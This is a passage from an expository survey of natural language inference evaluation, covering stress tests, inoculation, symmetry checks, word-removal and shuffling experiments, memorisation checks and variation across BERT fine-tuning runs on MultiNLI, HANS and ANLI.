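Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo later ran the same tests on the larger versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained transformer, in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020). The table gives accuracy in percent. For tests with two versions, it gives accuracy on the matched examples.

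| Test | Stacked encoder | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original development set | 74.2 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 47.2 | 61.2 | 71.0 | 64.3 |
| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 39.5 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 59.0 |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 48.2 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| One misspelled word in the hypothesis | 51.1 | 79.5 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
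| Antonyms | 15.1 | 64.6 | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| Numbers | 21.2 | 56.8 | 63.9 | 64.9 |

The stacked encoder was the best of the six older models on the original examples, but its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 47.2% when "and true is true" was added and to 39.5% when "and false is not true" was added. On the number test, none of the six reached the 33% expected from guessing. On the antonym test, an average of 86% of their errors were predictions of "entailment", which again suggests that they were matching words. Of the antonym pairs that even the weakest model recognised, 90% appeared in contradictions in MultiNLI's training data, compared with 57% of the pairs that even the strongest model missed. This agrees with what Glockner and colleagues found for ESIM.

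Pretraining helped a great deal with antonyms, numbers and long premises, but much less with the phrases added to the hypothesis, which still lowered the three transformers' scores by 18 to 31 points.

Adding a phrase containing "not" made the older models answer "neutral" too often, but it did not increase their false "contradiction" errors, even though the word is associated with contradiction. Adding "and true is true" raised the share of a simple LSTM's errors that were false "neutral" answers from 38.5% to 83.2%. Naik and colleagues concluded that the models treated a lower proportion of shared words as evidence against entailment. MultiNLI's neutral hypotheses often contain an added detail, and the models may have treated the extra phrase as one.

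This account doesn't fit all the transformers. BERT and XLNet also mislabeled entailment pairs as neutral, but 89% of RoBERTa's errors with "and true is true" were neutral pairs that it labeled as entailment. XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20% when Aspillaga and colleagues added the phrase once, then recovered almost completely as they repeated it up to five times. If XLNet were only counting unmatched words, the repetitions should have lowered its accuracy further.

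People don't normally write phrases like "and true is true", and readers may look for a meaning that isn't there because they usually assume a writer includes a phrase for a reason. Naik and colleagues therefore had three annotators label some of the altered pairs. Their labels matched the gold labels 91% of the time when the phrase was in the hypothesis and 85% when it was in the premise. A single annotator's label matches the gold label on 88.7% of ordinary MultiNLI examples, so the odd wording gave people little trouble.

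The paper gives no such figure for "and false is not true", which caused the largest drop. People would probably handle it about as well, since the construction is the same. At least two of the three annotators confirmed the label on 86% of the sampled antonym examples and 91% of the sampled number examples, and they judged 98% of the number examples trivial. Some of the antonym labels are therefore wrong, but far too few to explain a score of 15.1%. The objection is stronger against conclusions about ordinary text, where these phrases almost never appear.

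### Separating gaps in the data from limits of the model

Like the errors on HANS, a failed stress test can result from gaps in the training data or limits of the model. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of this research, points out that distinguishing the two causes requires training examples as well as a test set.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to do this that needs little extra data. They took a model already trained on the original dataset and trained it further on a small sample of challenge examples, from a handful to 1,000. They stopped when accuracy on the original development set had not improved for five passes through the sample. They then measured accuracy on the original test set and on the rest of the challenge set, and compared each with its value before the extra training. The table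 shows how they interpreted the possible results and which stress tests produced them for ESIM and DAM.

| Result of the extra training | Interpretation | Stress tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The challenge score rises close to the original score, which stays high | The original training data lacked examples of this kind | "and true is true" and "and false is not true" in the hypothesis |
| Neither score changes much | The model cannot adapt to the challenge examples | Misspellings, long premises |
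| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has artifacts that the other lacks | Numbers |

For both phrases added to the hypothesis, extra training on 100 examples was enough to close over 90% of the gap between ESIM's original and challenge scores. MultiNLI's training set is nearly 4,000 times as large. Long premises had lowered ESIM's score by only 2.5 points, but that gap remained after the extra training.

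The number test gave the strangest result. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues thought it very unlikely that a model could learn arithmetic from so few. They found that three rules could label 82% of the test without looking at the numbers:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This gets 1,235 examples right.
- If the hypothesis contains one of the phrases, answer "neutral". This gets 2,532 right and 132 wrong.
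- In the remaining examples, the premise contains one of the phrases. Answering "entailment" gets 2,466 right and 1,231 wrong.

Together the rules are right on 6,233 of the 7,596 examples. (Naik and colleagues' description of how they built the set implies that "premise" and "hypothesis" should be swapped in these rules, but the phrase's position predicts most labels either way.) The test, which was meant to expose shortcuts, therefore contains one. This did little harm while models had no training on the test's examples, but a model that does well after such training may have learned only to predict labels from the phrase's position.

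A model can also close the gap without learning the general rule. Naik and colleagues had tried a larger version of the same experiment, adding a copy of every training example with "and false is not true" in the hypothesis. Their simple LSTM then scored 68.9% on the test with that phrase, up from 51.4% and close to its 70.2% on the original examples. When the test used "and green is not red" instead, it scored 49.0%. The model had learned to ignore one particular phrase rather than any phrase that is always true. McCoy and colleagues guarded against this problem by testing on sentence templates left out of the added data. Inoculation has no such check, because its training and test examples come from the same challenge set.

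The method also works poorly if most challenge examples have the same label. Every pair in the antonym test is a contradiction, so a model would only need to learn to answer "contradiction" every time.

A model's failure to improve after inoculation is also only weak evidence of a permanent limit. The three transformers lost less than 3 points on long premises, while the stacked encoder lost 26, so at least that problem depended on the type of model. Inoculation had suggested that the problem with phrases added to the hypothesis came from the training data, and the transformers, fine-tuned on the same MultiNLI data, still did badly on them.

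*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) later applied inoculation to a large RoBERTa model that judged hypotheses against tables of facts. After training on 100 to 300 extra examples, the model improved on altered hypotheses and altered tables but got worse on the original test sets. This resembles the result for numbers. It is hard to tell from this pattern alone whether the model, the original data or the altered examples were at fault.

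### Swapping the two sentences

Researchers can also look for errors without writing new sentences or collecting new labels, by swapping the premise and hypothesis. Two sentences contradict each other if they can't both be true, whatever their order, so a model that labels a pair a contradiction should give the same label after the swap. Entailment, however, can hold in only one direction. "Two people are surfing in the ocean" entails "There are people outside", but not the reverse, since people outside may not be surfing.

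Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, tested whether DAM, ESIM and the cBiLSTM (an older LSTM model) followed this rule and three others on SNLI's training set. The table shows how often each model broke a rule, as a percentage of the cases where its own answers made the rule apply.

| Rule | cBiLSTM | DAM | ESIM |
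| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every sentence entails itself | 23.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A | 46.2 | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| If A entails B, then B does not contradict A | 12.3 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| If A is neutral towards B, then B does not contradict A | 18.9 | 16.3 | 10.1 |

The models had trained on these pairs in their original order, so the rates might be higher for new sentences. Minervini and Riedel noticed that the violations were often related to sentence length, and that models tended to predict entailment when the premise was longer than the hypothesis. SNLI's premises are usually longer, and swapping the two sentences reverses this.

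Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, tested the smaller BERT on 100,000 pairs of photo captions that it had not seen in training. They reported that if BERT called a pair a contradiction in one order, there was about a 60% chance that it gave a different label in the other. This overstates the chance that a given contradiction changes, because of how they counted. In one run, BERT labelled 18,679 pairs contradictions in the first order and kept that label for 10,712 of them after the swap. That leaves 7,967, or 43%, that changed. Another 8,124 pairs were contradictions only in the second order. Li and colleagues counted every pair that was a contradiction in at least one order:

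(7,967 + 8,124) / (18,679 + 8,124) = 16,091 / 26,803 ≈ 60%

The 43% is the rate to compare with Minervini and Riedel's. It is far above ESIM's 9.8%, but the two studies used different sentences, so the gap doesn't show that BERT was less consistent than ESIM. On the same captions, an LSTM model broke the rule slightly less often than BERT (54%, compared with 60%, by Li and colleagues' count), although BERT did better on ordinary tests. Contradiction and neutral are both defensible labels for many of these pairs, because it's unclear whether the captions must describe the same scene, but it's much harder to defend changing the label when the captions are swapped.

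Li and colleagues also checked whether BERT's answers were consistent across sets of three sentences. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence must contradict the third. When BERT labeled the first two sentences an entailment and the last two a contradiction, it failed to label the first and third a contradiction about half the time. Across four such transitivity rules, it broke at least one in about 15% of the cases where any of them applied.

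The researchers then trained BERT to be more consistent. For each pair, they added this penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

| log *c*(P, H) − log *c*(H, P) |

Here *c*(P, H) is the probability that the model gives to contradiction when P is the premise and H the hypothesis. The penalty is zero when swapping P and H leaves this probability unchanged. With a similar penalty for transitivity, the 60% rate fell to 24%, but accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.2% on SNLI and from 83.5% to 84.2% on MultiNLI. The large gain in consistency thus had almost no effect on ordinary test scores. However, a model that always answered "neutral" would never break the swapping rule, and part of the gain came from BERT predicting contradiction less often. It now labelled only 4,685 of the 100,000 pairs contradictions in the first order, a quarter of the earlier number.

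Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, questioned whether a contradiction must remain one when the premise and hypothesis are swapped. They noted that SNLI's premises are photo captions, which describe things that happened, so they are always possible. If a contradiction requires a possible premise, a pair whose hypothesis describes something impossible can stop being a contradiction after the swap. This exception probably covers few examples, since workers rarely had reason to describe impossible scenes.

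Blanck and colleagues took 3,023 contradictions that a RoBERTa-based model had labelled correctly and swapped the premise and hypothesis. The model kept its label for 79.5% of them and changed it to neutral for 20.1%. They read 50 of the pairs whose label had changed to neutral. In 25 of them, the swap put a phrase such as "The man" in the premise and "A man" in the hypothesis. In the original order, "the man" refers back to the man in the caption, but after the swap, "a man" could be someone else. Another seven pairs were arguably neutral in both orders. Among 50 pairs that the model still labelled as contradictions, only eight had the problem with "a" and "the". Some violations of symmetry are therefore reasonable answers to a pair whose meaning changed slightly, and the published rates are probably too high as measures of faulty logic.

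### Consistency in large language models

Large language models also break the rule that two contradictory sentences still contradict each other when swapped. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025), they judged sentences from the abstracts of mathematics papers on category theory. After a swap, 49 contradictions were no longer labeled contradictions. That is about a tenth of the total, which the paper gives both as 495 and as 5 times 93, or 465. Some of the 49 may be scoring errors, because a script took each label from keywords in the first sentence of a model's response, a method the researchers acknowledge could fail. De Paiva and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the people who annotated SICK gave asymmetric labels at a higher rate.

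They found an even simpler error in 3 of 2,312 cases, where a model denied that a sentence entailed itself. In one response, the model correctly described the two sentences as identical, then concluded that there was no inference between them and answered "neutral". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a related confusion in formal proofs. Two statements are complements if either is the negation of the other, so their order doesn't matter, but every model in the study got this wrong at least once.

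Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, used rewording instead of swapping. They wrote 350 short logic questions and four variants of each, for example by adding a double negation or turning "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P". A model counted as consistent on a question only if it got all five versions right. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3%. The larger GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6%. An older model built for step-by-step reasoning, o4-mini, was consistent on 96.9%.

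Requiring five right answers makes the gap look large. A model that was right 90% of the time on each version, with unrelated errors, would be consistent on only 59% (0.9⁵) of the questions. But the errors were concentrated in particular rewordings. GPT-5.4-mini handled 98.7% of the passive-voice versions but only 72.4% of the "if not Q then not P" versions. There is no human score for comparison, and people may also have trouble with a question such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?"

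GPT-5.4's consistency on nested negations rose from 50% to 94% when its reasoning was set to high, but its consistency on questions about words such as "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. It answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times in the latter category, and Gu and Chen counted all of those answers as wrong. Some might be defensible if the question involved inferring "some" from "all", because in modern logic "All A are B" is true even if there are no As, whereas "Some A are B" is not.

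*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) tested whether models detect premises that contradict each other. Five open-weight, instruction-tuned models scored zero. They usually followed the chain of statements to its end and answered "True", as if the contradictory premise were not there. Reasoning models did better but were still unreliable. SNLI would do little to teach this skill, because its premises are photo captions, and an accurate photo caption cannot contradict itself.

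## Answering correctly when words are removed or shuffled

Researchers have also damaged sentence pairs until a person could hardly tell what they meant, for example by deleting every noun, and checked whether the model still gave the gold label. If it did, it may have relied on a clue left by the annotators, but it could also have used what remained of the meaning or memorized the original example.

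In an early version of this test, *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) deleted the least important words from SNLI hypotheses one at a time, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The remaining fragments were often nonsense, yet the model was about as confident as before. Because the procedure only allowed deletions that left the answer unchanged, it couldn't measure how often missing words make no difference. Later studies avoided this problem by altering every example in the same way.

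### Fine-tuned encoders on damaged sentences

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, removed one class of words at a time from MultiNLI. BERT, fine-tuned on the ordinary training data, scored 83.7% on complete pairs, 74.0% without verbs, 69.8% without nouns, and 52.9% with only nouns and verbs left. They took the high scores without nouns as a sign that BERT was using clues in the data rather than the meaning of the sentences.

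Some of the examples support a milder conclusion. BERT correctly found a contradiction between "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a." A person could guess this too, because "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the missing nouns were. It is harder to see how anyone could know that "The, or Where the?" entails "The of saving", which BERT also got right.

A model might also guess the missing words. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* with RoBERTa, whose MultiNLI accuracy fell from 87.9% to 72.9% when nouns were removed. On a dataset of paraphrases, RoBERTa guessed a missing noun correctly 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, but only 14.7% when all the other nouns were missing too. Guessing missing words therefore probably explains only a small part of its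 remaining accuracy.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, kept all the words but shuffled both sentences of each pair in 100 ways, so that no word stayed in its original position. The larger RoBERTa gave the gold label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of MultiNLI's examples, but a model guessing at random would also almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. A more useful measure is RoBERTa's accuracy on shuffled versions of the pairs it had originally labelled correctly, which averaged 71%.

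Two NLI experts labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa got all 200 right, but only because Sinha and colleagues had selected pairs it labelled correctly. On the half that RoBERTa had also labelled correctly before they were shuffled, the experts scored 65% and 41%. The better expert's 65% is not far below RoBERTa's 71% average, although the selected pairs may have been easier than most. People can evidently recover some meaning from shuffled sentences, though with difficulty.

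People and models differ more clearly in how they treat shuffled sentences. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) sorted the words of each hypothesis alphabetically. Crowdworkers judged 94% of a sample of the sorted sentences incomprehensible, but RoBERTa kept its original answer for 79% of the MultiNLI pairs, with an average confidence of about 95%. RoBERTa could not reject a sentence, but it could have given the three labels similar probabilities. When the hypothesis was just the premise's own words in alphabetical order, RoBERTa answered "entailment" 90.5% of the time, as the lexical overlap heuristic predicts.

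Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled pairs. The share of examples for which it labelled at least one shuffled version correctly then fell from 98% to 33%, while its accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI examples went from 90.5% to 90.8%. Someone who saw only the ordinary score could not tell whether a model readily labelled scrambled sentences or had learned not to.

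### Measuring how much performance remains

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated these experiments on eight large language models. They compared MultiNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool a strong model. An LLM may have seen either dataset in pretraining, so they also wanted to know whether any success on pairs with removed or shuffled words came from memorisation or from shortcuts.

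A loss of 15 points means more for a model that scored 55% on complete pairs than for one that scored 90%. They therefore calculated how much of a model's advantage over chance survives:

R = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

The clean score is the accuracy on complete pairs, and the perturbed score is the accuracy on damaged ones. In their own run, RoBERTa scored 87.8% on complete MultiNLI pairs and 72.8% without nouns. With three labels, chance is 33.3%, so

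R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72

RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance performance. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) had used a similar score for shuffled words, but it reported the share lost instead of the share kept. It tested only examples that a model had classified correctly before shuffling, so accuracy on the unshuffled versions was always 100%.

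When nouns were removed from MultiNLI pairs, the LLM DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, compared with 52% when the pairs were complete. A model that answers "neutral" almost every time will score near chance even if its probabilities still distinguish contradictions from entailments. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) had described such biases in GPT-3, which favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt or near its end.

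Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all the pairs damaged in the same way. The scores are log-probabilities, which are closer to zero for more likely answers. Suppose "neutral" averages −0.2 and "contradiction" averages −3.0, and one pair scores −0.6 for "neutral" and −1.2 for "contradiction". Subtracting the averages gives −0.4 and +1.8, which changes the answer from "neutral" to "contradiction". The correction doesn't use the gold labels.

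The correction made a large difference for DeepSeek, which kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy and 49% after correction. The corrected figure describes how much information remains in the model's scores, but someone reading its answers would see the lower accuracy.

### MultiNLI compared with ANLI

The table gives accuracy on complete pairs and the share of above-chance performance (R) that each system kept. The ANLI figures are averages over the dataset's three rounds. RoBERTa's ANLI figures come from a larger version of the model trained on several NLI datasets, including ANLI.

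| System | MultiNLI accuracy (%) | R without nouns | R without verbs | ANLI accuracy (%) | R without nouns | R without verbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 81 | 56.1 | 24 | 66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 74 | 75.2 | 29 | 60 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 79 | 61.6 | 19 | 49 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 76 | 51.4 | 14 | 50 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 66 | 55.6 | 25 | 56 |
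| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71 | 71.4 | 26 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 64 | 57.7 | 25 | 58 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 50 | 63.6 | 23 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 60 | 77.9 | 38 | 68 |

When the nouns were removed, every system that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Mistral's 36% is not corrected for bias because the model returned no answer scores. Model size made little difference between the two OLMo models. When the words were shuffled, the six LLMs with corrected scores kept 32% to 52% on MultiNLI and 2% to 26% on ANLI.

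Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%). Its MultiNLI figure is within the range of the other systems, so it stands out mainly for its higher ANLI figure. Reasoning may have helped it reconstruct what was missing, but one model is weak evidence for that. Grok's scores are also uncorrected and come from only 400 examples per task, so the 43% is uncertain by more than ten points either way.

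Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attributed the contrast to the datasets because very different systems showed it. That seems right, but the datasets differ in more than their clues. *NLI Data Sanity Check* reports counts showing that deleting the nouns removes about 28 words from an average pair in ANLI's first round and about 8 from a MultiNLI pair. ANLI's labels also depend more on details. When numbers were deleted from the text, the four open-weight LLMs kept 96% to 98% of their accuracy on MultiNLI and 65% to 71% on ANLI.

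Given only the hypothesis, six LLMs kept 17% to 39% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI and 15% to 37% on ANLI. Three of them, including GPT-4o, kept a larger share on ANLI, so clues in the hypothesis can't fully explain the difference between the two benchmarks when nouns are removed. Many ANLI hypotheses are about subjects from Wikipedia, so a model may already know whether they are true, but not once the nouns are gone.

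### Testing for memorisation

MultiNLI has been online since 2017, so a model might have memorised its examples and still give the right labels when words are removed or shuffled. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorisation in three ways.

They first hid a word in each example and asked Qwen to supply it. Qwen was right 43% to 70% of the time on the sentence-pair tasks, mostly because the hidden word also appeared in the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the example, accuracy fell to between 23% and 35%, and was about the same on MultiNLI as on ANLI.

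They then checked the probability each model assigned to the least likely words of an example, since these words tend to be less improbable in text the model was trained on. By this measure, the first two rounds of ANLI looked the most like training data for OLMo 3 32B, but Qwen showed no such pattern. They also searched OLMo's public pretraining data for exact sequences of 13 tokens, and found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round and 21% of MultiNLI's, but at most 4% of the long hypotheses from either dataset. The models had thus been trained on more of ANLI's source text, yet they did worse on damaged ANLI pairs.

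Within each dataset, accuracy after words were removed or shuffled was no more stable for examples whose premise appeared in the pretraining data than for the rest. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction, when about four would be expected by chance. This is good evidence that familiarity with a premise doesn't help. The evidence about memorised labels is weaker, because too few hypotheses appeared in the data for a similar comparison.

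The search also covered only the pretraining data of OLMo 2, the previous version. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a later training stage included Flan, a collection of instruction data reused from OLMo 2. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the developers had removed evaluation benchmark examples from Flan. If MultiNLI was not among those benchmarks, the models could have trained on its labelled examples without the search detecting it.

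Madaan and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They searched the training data of two models they had built and found text from large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI, probably because the premises come from public sources. Excluding the affected examples barely changed the models' scores.

Models can also answer without the evidence by using their knowledge of the world, as McKenna and colleagues had found with random premises. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested for this on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages. A simple classifier could not predict the yes-or-no answers from the wording of the questions. Yet without the passages, five LLMs kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, measured by how well their scores separated "yes" from "no". The LLMs probably knew many of the answers already.

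### Testing for shortcuts

If clues in the hypothesis explain the results on MultiNLI, removing nouns should lower scores less on examples that contain those clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a hypothesis-only classifier to divide the examples into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on easy examples than on hard ones when nouns were removed, 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern, though removing nouns produced smaller differences (4.0 and 2.0 points).

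The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs remained. This removed function words such as "not" and "no", which are among MultiNLI's strongest clues, and the easy examples lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than the hard ones. However, OLMo 3 32B started 6.2 points higher on the easy examples, so they would lose 6.2 points more if both groups fell to the same accuracy. The reversal is therefore consistent with the clues no longer helping, and doesn't show that their absence did any extra harm.

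Another of the study's results also suggests that negation words helped the models on MultiNLI. When adverbs, which include "not" and "never", were kept along with the nouns and verbs, the four open-weight models retained 19 to 24 percentage points more of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but only 1 to 5 more on ANLI. Some of that gain may reflect real inference, since "not" also changes what a sentence means.

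The other five LLMs did not show the full pattern on MultiNLI. With nouns removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy examples than on hard ones, the opposite of the prediction. DeepSeek showed the expected difference only without the premise, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. The classifier considers only single words and two-word sequences, so these models may use clues it cannot detect. Their training data is not public, so memorisation is also possible.

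### New examples that no model had seen

To rule out memorisation more directly, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new examples. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two LLMs from outside the study write most of the hypotheses. For 168 examples, the LLMs followed MultiNLI's instructions and saw some of its training pairs. For another 148, the instructions prohibited the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 examples paired sentences from the first versions of new Wikipedia articles with sentences from the current versions.

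The hypothesis-only classifier labelled 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style examples correctly, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI itself. This agrees with Proebsting and Poliak's finding that LLMs repeat the annotators' habits more strongly. The classifier scored 41.9% on the examples written without clues, and with so few examples that score is barely distinguishable from chance.

The table shows accuracy on complete examples written without clues, and the share of above-chance performance each model kept on both kinds.

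| Model | Accuracy without clues (%) | R without nouns: MultiNLI-style / no clues | R with only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI-style / no clues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3 | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0 | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6 | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0 | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6 | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
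| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9 | 50 / 42 | not tested |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style examples. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more of it on the examples written without clues. Memorisation cannot produce this pattern, because the examples were new. But the two styles also differ in other ways. The hypotheses written without clues are longer, and their labels may depend more on nouns and verbs, which would also produce both results.

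A comparison within the MultiNLI-style examples avoids that problem. Removing the nouns lowered the models' scores by 11 to 28 points less on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right than on the others, and the difference was statistically reliable for seven of the eight models. GPT-4o, Mistral and Grok showed the expected effect here, though they had not shown it on MultiNLI. This is the study's best evidence that the models can exploit such clues, but the clues in the new examples are stronger and may not be typical of MultiNLI.

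The absolute scores are less reliable than the comparisons. Most of the new examples had a single annotator, and none of the 14 volunteers was a native English speaker. The researchers also used only one prompt wording per task, and different wording might have changed the scores.

On complete examples without the best-known clues, the models were right 93% to 98% of the time. The examples were probably easier than MultiNLI's, because the researchers kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label. Even so, guessing from the hypothesis alone could not have produced such scores, so the models must have drawn these inferences from both sentences. The models' success on MultiNLI pairs without nouns shows that clues can be enough for many correct answers, but a model that can use those clues may still understand complete sentences.

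## Why training rewarded shortcuts and the test set did not expose them

The smaller BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI but only 12% on the HANS examples where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it. Both results are possible because accuracy is an average over the whole test set, and MultiNLI has very few examples like those in HANS. MultiNLI's test set is in-distribution, meaning that its makers collected it in the same way as the training data, so a kind of example that is rare in the training data is probably just as rare in the test set.

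### How little a rare kind of example affects the score

Suppose a test set has *k* kinds of example. The overall accuracy *A* is

*A* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

where each *w* is the share of the test set that belongs to one kind and each *a* is the accuracy on that kind. A model that improves from 0% to 100% on one kind raises its overall accuracy by that kind's share and no more.

McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training examples that support each of their three heuristics and those that contradict it. The last two columns are calculated from those counts and the training set's total of 392,702 pairs.

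| Heuristic | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples | How often the heuristic is right (%) | Contradicting examples as a share of the training set (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2 | 0.066 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7 | 0.018 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5 | 0.015 |

The matched development set has 9,815 examples. If counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic are as common there as in the training data, it contains six or seven of them. Getting all of them wrong instead of right would lower a model's score by about 0.07 points. The margin of sampling error for a score of 84% on a set this size is about ten times larger, at 0.7 points either way.

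The same weighting applies during training. Fine-tuning reduces the average loss, and the loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a model notices only that all the hypothesis's words are in the premise, and so gives entailment a probability of 89.2%. If we ignore the difference between neutral and contradiction, its average loss on the 2,419 pairs of this kind is

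−0.892 ln 0.892 − 0.108 ln 0.108 ≈ 0.34

These pairs make up 0.62% of the training set. Learning enough grammar to label all of them perfectly would lower the average loss by only 0.34 × 0.0062, or about 0.002. For comparison, a model that gives each of the three labels the same probability has an average loss of 1.10.

Even among the 261 counterexamples, 133 are weak evidence against the heuristic. In these, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle them by learning a second shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" when only the premise has a negation. The other 128 would require more than these two shortcuts.

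Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 727 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap instead of 261. They don't explain the difference, which could come from how each group treated punctuation and capital letters, for example. Even 727 counterexamples would be less than 0.2% of the training set.

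This argument doesn't cover every shortcut. The test set hardly penalised assuming entailment when the words matched, but it did penalise ignoring the premise altogether. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got about 45% of the matched test set wrong, so a model that relied entirely on the same clues would have had a conspicuously low score.

### One hundred training runs

If a rare kind of example barely affects the score, models with the same score could treat that kind very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this by fine-tuning the smaller BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting values of the classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

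On the matched development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly and 526 incorrectly. Some of the 526 probably have faulty gold labels. Others need world knowledge or counting, and in some the premise and hypothesis share many words. In one of these, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses.

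The same models differed greatly in accuracy on HANS, mainly on hypotheses that rearrange words from the premise. The table gives their accuracy on these hypotheses when the correct answer was non-entailment.

| Type of sentence | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Extra phrase, such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 |
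| Relative clause, such as "who the tourists saw" | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| Conjunction, such as "the presidents and the tourists" | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive with the roles reversed | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Someone choosing among the 100 models by MultiNLI score could not have known whether the chosen model rejected two thirds of the subject-object swaps or none. The variation also explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies of the smaller BERT, which reported 0% and 73% on these swaps. But 73% is higher than the score of any of the 100 runs, so differences in training settings probably mattered too. In 2026, *UNMASK* still found large variation across three runs of BERT, which averaged 9.5% on this group of examples with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

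Part of the reason for such wide swings is that HANS repeats the same few sentence patterns. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several models ten times each. After adjusting for the size of each dataset, they found that scores on some challenge sets varied up to 27 times as much as scores on MultiNLI. They explained this by splitting the variance of a model's accuracy into two parts:

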